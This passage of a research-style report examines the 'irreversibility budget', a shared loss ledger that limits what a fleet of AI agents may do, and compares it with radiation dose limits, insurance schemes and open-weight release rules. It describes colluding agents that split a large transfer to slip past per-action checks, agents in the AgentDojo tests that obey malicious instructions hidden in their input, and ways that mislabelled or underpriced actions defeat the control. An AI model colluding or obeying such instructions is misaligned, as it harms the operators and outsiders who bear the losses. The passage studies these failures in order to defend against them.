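An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run the model. No single operator has all the logs or can switch off every copy. If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw such a model from the market, downloads from the official page would stop, but existing copies would keep working.

The limit is easy to enforce for some uses of downloaded models. A company that uses a downloaded model to pay its suppliers has the same logs and bank records as one that rents a model from its developer, so it can hold the same allowance. Businesses that host open-weight models for paying customers could report traffic and cut off a customer, much as a developer can. Neither approach covers private copies, including those that criminals run.

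A US licensee that transfers one of the more hazardous sealed radioactive sources has to report it to a national register by the end of the next business day, and every January it has to check its stock against the register. The register works because a source that arrives at one site has left another. People can copy a model's parameters any number of times without moving the original, so a register of model transfers would soon be out of date.

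The decision to publish is the only dependable point of control for private copies. A regulator could require the developer to estimate the harm from all copies over the model's useful life and compare it with a fixed total before release. Anterola and colleagues estimate that open access to one capable model would cause $67.9 billion a year in extra cybercrime, against a tolerated level of $1 billion. On those figures, the developer could not release such a model with open weights.

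Such a refusal would keep outside researchers from studying the model more closely than they could a hosted one, and small companies from using it without depending on a single supplier. The estimate is also rough. But a regulator can reverse a refusal when better evidence arrives, and it can't reverse publication because it has no way to recall the copies.

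## A fleet allowance built in software: the irreversibility budget

The closest existing counterpart to a worker's dose account is the "irreversibility budget", a software design that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler published in September 2026. It keeps a running total of the losses that a fleet may be unable to undo, and blocks any action that would take the total past a set limit. The design borrows from databases, finance and above all operating systems, not from radiation protection. An operating system divides a computer's memory among programs and rejects a request when too little is left.

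*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) used the name a few months earlier, in March, for a limit on military agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and an agent whose total score reaches its budget must stop until a human authorises more. In the paper's worked scenario, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each but only 25 together, so they cannot all use their full budgets. The scores have no unit, so nobody could say how much harm a total of 25 allows. Mohammadi's version instead puts a price on each action.

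### The charge for one action

The charge is an estimate of the loss that remains after the operator has cancelled, refunded or recovered whatever it can. Because that loss varies, the system charges a high percentile of it. Mohammadi's simulation uses the 95th, so the loss exceeds the charge only one time in 20.

In the simulation, the operator recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average, but in the worst 5% of cases it recovers less than 48%. The charge is therefore 52% of the price. For a $50,000 order:

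Charge: $50,000 × 0.52 = $26,000

Average loss: $50,000 × 0.25 = $12,500

The payment fleet in earlier sections deducted only the average loss, which leaves no margin for losses above the average. Here the deduction is about twice the average loss.

Software outside the model, not the agent, determines the charge for each action. It identifies the type of action from the tool used, the request sent and, later, the receipt that shows what happened. A compromised agent can therefore propose an irreversible transfer but cannot label it refundable. If the software does not recognise an action, it applies the highest charge among the types the action could be.

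When losses have no common unit, the charge can list separate amounts for money, lost data, downtime and legal exposure. That would mean keeping several accounts, but Mohammadi tested only monetary charges.

### Three ledgers and a reservation

Every action counts against three ledgers. One belongs to the agent, one to the workflow (the job it is working on, often with other agents) and one to the tenant, the customer that owns the agents. Each ledger has a budget for a set period, called a window. The software handles an action in four steps:

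1. **Price.** It calculates the charge.
2. **Check.** It adds the charge to what each ledger has already reserved or spent. If any of the three totals would exceed its budget, it refuses the action.
3. **Reserve.** Otherwise, it sets the charge aside in all three ledgers.
4. **Confirm or cancel.** If the action goes ahead, the reserved amount counts as spent. If the agent cancels the action or successfully reverses it, the amount returns to the ledgers.

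The check and the reservation form a single operation that no other agent can interrupt. Suppose $30,000 is left and two agents each try to place a $50,000 order, which carries a $26,000 charge. If both checked before either reserved, both charges would be approved, and together they would exceed the remaining budget by $22,000. With a single operation, only $4,000 is left when the second agent checks.

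The accounting is fast. Reserving and confirming took 2.6 millionths of a second on one machine that held the ledgers in memory. A system that had to survive crashes or coordinate several machines would be slower.

### Fifty agents and one price alert

Mohammadi's main example is a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each looks after one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company is willing to risk $250,000 in a trading day. Then an alert about a jump in a supplier's prices gives every agent a good reason to buy at once.

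If each of the 50 agents places a $50,000 order, every order passes its own check, but the company has committed $2.5 million. The expected loss after recovery is 50 × $12,500, or $625,000, two and a half times what the company tolerates.

With a shared budget of $250,000, the first nine orders reserve $234,000. A tenth would bring the total to $260,000, so the software refuses it. The remaining $16,000 could still cover a smaller order of up to about $30,700. The expected loss on the nine orders is $112,500, less than half the budget.

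### What the simulation found

The simulation divides the day into 1,000 short steps. In calm periods each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase at each step, and the alert raises this to 5% for 50 steps. The agents make about 24 proposals in calm periods and 125 during those 50 steps, with a median price of about $15,000. Mohammadi ran each setting 300 times.

With only the checks on individual orders, the fleet exceeded the tolerance in every run. With the shared budget it never did, though 300 clean runs still leave room for a true rate of up to 1.3%. Mohammadi then changed the size of the fleet and kept the tolerance at $250,000:

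| Agents | Loss with individual checks only | Loss with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 of the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 |

The figure of 0.48 is the average loss divided by the charge (0.25 ÷ 0.52), so it is the average loss when the ledger is full. The figure of 48 depends partly on the fixed tolerance, because a company with 20 times as many agents would probably accept a larger loss. But individual checks would not keep the fleet within whatever total the company chose.

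Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which stops the fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker detected them immediately, and at 2.2 times when they took 50 steps to appear. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a related result for a single agent, that neither review nor the ability to undo actions can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible.

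In another test, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces so small that the individual checks let all of it through. The shared budget let through only $459,000, however small the pieces were, because the charges on that amount come to about $239,000 and nearly fill the ledger.

### Refused work and patient attackers

The budget admitted all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders in the burst. Some of the refused orders may have been the best purchases of the day, since the alert gave the agents a real reason to buy. Basic admission depends only on the charge and the balance, so an early order of little value can use up budget that a better one needs later. Once the budget is used up, routine orders also have to wait for the next window.

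A larger budget allows more of the burst, but with a budget of twice the tolerance, the fleet exceeded the tolerance in 33% of runs. A company might think it has room for a larger budget because losses with a full ledger average only about half the tolerance.

Mohammadi tested several remedies:

- **Approved exceptions.** An authority that could approve up to 50 extra actions per window restored work after the burst to 93%, at the cost of $75,000 more at risk. These approvals go into a separate account, so they do not raise the ordinary budget and an auditor can see them.
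- **Separate workflow budgets.** When a rogue workflow drew on the shared budget, another workflow completed only 48% of its work. A sub-budget of 60% of the total raised that to 89%.
- **A cap for each agent.** Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget cut the amount that the colluding agents could move from $459,000 to $200,000.

A patient attacker can also spread a campaign over several windows, much as a worker's dose can straddle two calendar years. When the budget reset after each of three windows, 72% of such a campaign got through. A single ledger for the whole period, with its limit set at 1.5 times the tolerance, either halted the fleet's work or made no difference. An operator needs short windows to limit bursts and a long one to limit campaigns, but Mohammadi has not shown how to set the long one.

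### When the charges are wrong

The ledger can guarantee only that the charges stay within the budget:

sum of charges ≤ budget

The company wants a different guarantee:

sum of actual losses ≤ tolerance

The first holds as long as the software works and identifies the acting agent correctly. The second also requires the charges to be high enough. If they are too low, a fleet can cause excessive losses while its ledger stays within the limit, just as the shielded dosimeters at Fukushima understated workers' doses.

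When Mohammadi halved the charges, the fleet exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. The halved charge is 26% of the price and the average loss is 25%, so a fleet with a full ledger loses about 96% of the tolerance on average, and chance variation often pushes the loss above the tolerance. Doubling the budget has the same effect as halving the charges, so the two failure rates are nearly equal.

Charges that are too high block valuable actions. At four times the correct level, only 5% of the proposed value went ahead. An operator would notice this immediately, but might not discover that charges were too low until losses occurred. Mohammadi therefore recommends erring on the high side.

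Mislabelling an action is worse than mispricing it. When the colluding agents' transfers counted as refundable, $1.0 million got through and 77% of runs exceeded the tolerance. The design tries to prevent this by not letting agents label their own actions, but that protection depends on whoever maintains the list of action types.

In the hardest case, the common trigger also makes losses harder to recover, and the fleet exceeded its limit in 59% of runs. Mohammadi had the alert cut average recovery from 75% to 25%, so a $50,000 order loses $37,500 on average while the ledger still charges $26,000. Raising the charges once software detects the trigger helps only if detection is nearly instant. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance. A delay of ten was no better than no detection, because in ten steps fifty agents propose about 25 orders, enough with the routine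 ones to fill the ledger at the old charge.

Mohammadi calls setting charges this way the central open problem. The simulation cannot solve it, because Mohammadi chose the recovery rates and calculated the correct charges from them. A real operator would have to estimate both, and would have the least data about the rare days when recovery collapses.

### Evidence from 38,452 agent runs

To find out whether agents really act together, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public collections of tests. Actions with outside effects, such as payments, refunds and deletions, made up 22% of the tool calls.

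One collection, τ-bench, consists of customer service tasks. Mohammadi took the 165 tasks with at least three recorded attempts and treated the attempts at each task as a small fleet. Agents in the same fleet chose the same outside action far more often than they would have if their choices had not depended on the task.

The other collection, AgentDojo, tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Mohammadi looked at 35 of these instructions, each met by at least 20 agents working on different jobs. On average, 84% of the agents that met the same instruction took the same outside action. The lowest share for any instruction was 48%.

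The records support the claim that agents act alike when they meet the same task or instruction, but not Mohammadi's broader conclusion that common triggers are the normal case. The test designers supplied the tasks and planted the instructions, so the records cannot show how often a working fleet meets a common trigger. They also contain no losses, so they cannot show whether recovery gets worse when a common trigger occurs.

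### Other budgets for agents

Many systems use the word "budget" for something weaker. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for checking an agent's identity and authority, lets one agent give another a token that allows the recipient to spend up to, say, 50 cents. The token sets a ceiling but doesn't track a running balance, so a hundred such tokens could allow $50 of spending without exceeding the limit on any of them. *AIP* leaves tracking total spending to the software that runs the agents.

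*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes software that keeps a running total of losses for a single cryptocurrency wallet. Before the wallet signs a batch of transactions, the software adds the batch's unexplained loss to the losses so far and checks the sum against a budget for the session. This works because every asset it counts has a price, and the software refuses to move tokens without one.

### Insurance for each action

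An insurer's approach is to set money aside for each risky action. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes software that calculates a reserve for an action, deducts it from a fixed budget and then carries out the action only if nothing relevant has changed in the meantime. If the reserve does not fit within the remaining budget, the software substitutes something safer, such as recording a proposed deletion without performing it or drafting a large refund for a person to approve. A companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), presents this per-action cover as a replacement for yearly liability insurance.

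Chen's rules let several agents draw on one budget and prevent them from using the same part of it twice. The design is therefore closer to Mohammadi's than Mohammadi implies by classing it as a control on a single run of one agent. But Chen's tests gave each run or scenario its own budget, so they do not show how the system would handle a fleet.

Chen's guarantee also covers actual losses. It divides a permitted chance of error among the actions. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of error over 50 actions, each reserve must be sufficient with 99.9% probability:

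0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001

The chance that any of the 50 losses exceeds its reserve is then at most 5%, however closely the losses are linked. But with the recovery rates in Mohammadi's simulation, this protection would raise the charge from 52% of the price to about 76%, so the $250,000 budget would cover six $50,000 orders instead of nine. Each reserve also has to be correct given everything that has happened so far, so a trigger that the reserves don't account for would break this guarantee too.

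In one of Chen's tests, agents managed a database, and deleting a whole table required a reserve of about 6,400 units. With a budget of 6,250, no run deleted a table and the average loss was $227. With a budget of 6,500, 53% of runs carried out a destructive action and the average loss rose to $947, about as much as with no control. An operator that raises its budget to get more routine work done may therefore also permit the worst action available, unless that action has a separate cap.

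*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calculates insurance premiums from the customer, the task and the record of what the agent did. In a simulated set of customers, this reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. It did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium only moves a loss to the insurer. Reducing those losses required intervening before risky actions, which cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72% on 1,000 real records of coding agents. The dollar amounts come from scenarios and public incidents, since insurers do not yet have a history of claims for AI agents.

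A large pool of customers does not protect the insurer from a shared fault. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a faulty model update that costs every customer $10,000, and that customers otherwise lose $100 each. The average loss is:

0.01 × $10,000 + 0.99 × $100 = $199

If the insurer charges $199, a bad year costs it about fifty times what it collected, whether it has a hundred customers or a million. Xu and colleagues conclude that insuring such losses requires payout limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop. They also restrict their method to agents with a defined role and limited permissions, because the histories of general-purpose agents are too varied to compare.

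### A budget divided by cause

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a model published in November, divide a risk budget by the source of the risk rather than by agent or action:

total budget = data budget + hardware budget + model budget

Risk here means expected harm. Nobody can observe how much of it comes from each of the three sources, so CENTRY infers this from the system's behaviour. It predicts what the system will do next, measures how surprising the actual behaviour is, updates its estimates and adjusts the source that seems to be at fault.

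Banerjee and Raju give the example of an assistant that provides clinicians with information about medicines. It is normally cautious when asked about combining two drugs, but this time it replies that no special review or monitoring is needed. CENTRY had estimated a 4% chance of such a reply. It now estimates a 97.7% probability that the data source poses a raised risk, which is above that source's 30% threshold. The probabilities for the hardware and the model stay below their thresholds. CENTRY therefore switches off a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. Banerjee and Raju made up the numbers to illustrate the method, which they have not yet tested experimentally.

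CENTRY can promise that all three sources will stay within budget with a stated probability, but only if its own estimates are well calibrated. For a 95% chance over 100 steps, an even division allows each source a risk of breaching its budget at each step of:

0.05 ÷ (3 × 100) = 0.00017, or about one in 6,000

By the rule of three, an operator would need about 18,000 trials without a breach to confirm a rate that low.

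The budget in CENTRY is also a limit on the current level of risk, and past harm does not use it up. A source that exceeds its share today and falls below it tomorrow has its whole share available again. The budget is therefore more like the Illinois limit on dose in any one hour than the yearly limit. CENTRY could help an operator find out why a fleet is using up its allowance, but it would not track how much the fleet has used.

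### Part by part against radiation protection

Most parts of the dose system have some counterpart in Mohammadi's design:

| Radiation protection | Irreversibility budget | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sievert | Charge: 95th-percentile loss after recovery | The charge rests on the operator's estimates, not on decades of health data |
| Yearly dose limit | Tenant's budget for a window | The budget belongs to the owner of the agents, not to the person harmed |
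| Constraint on one source | Budgets for each agent and workflow | The software enforces these before the action |
| Dosimeter | Price based on the type of action | A badge measures exposure after it happens |
| Dose record | Ledger, checked against receipts | The ledger does not follow a harmed person from one company to another |
| Planned special exposure | Separate account for approved exceptions | Approvals do not depend on a lifetime total |
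| ALARA | None | Controls tighten only as the budget runs low |
| Regulator and licence | None | The design does not say who should choose the budget |

The software is stronger than the dose system in one respect, because its ledger can block an action that would exceed the budget. Curium learned that two workers had exceeded the dose limit only after they had been exposed.

The two empty rows matter most when the losses fall on outsiders. The purchasing company sets its own $250,000 tolerance and bears the loss, but when a hospital's agents leak records, patients bear much of the harm. The software would enforce a budget of 10 leaked records or 10,000 equally well.
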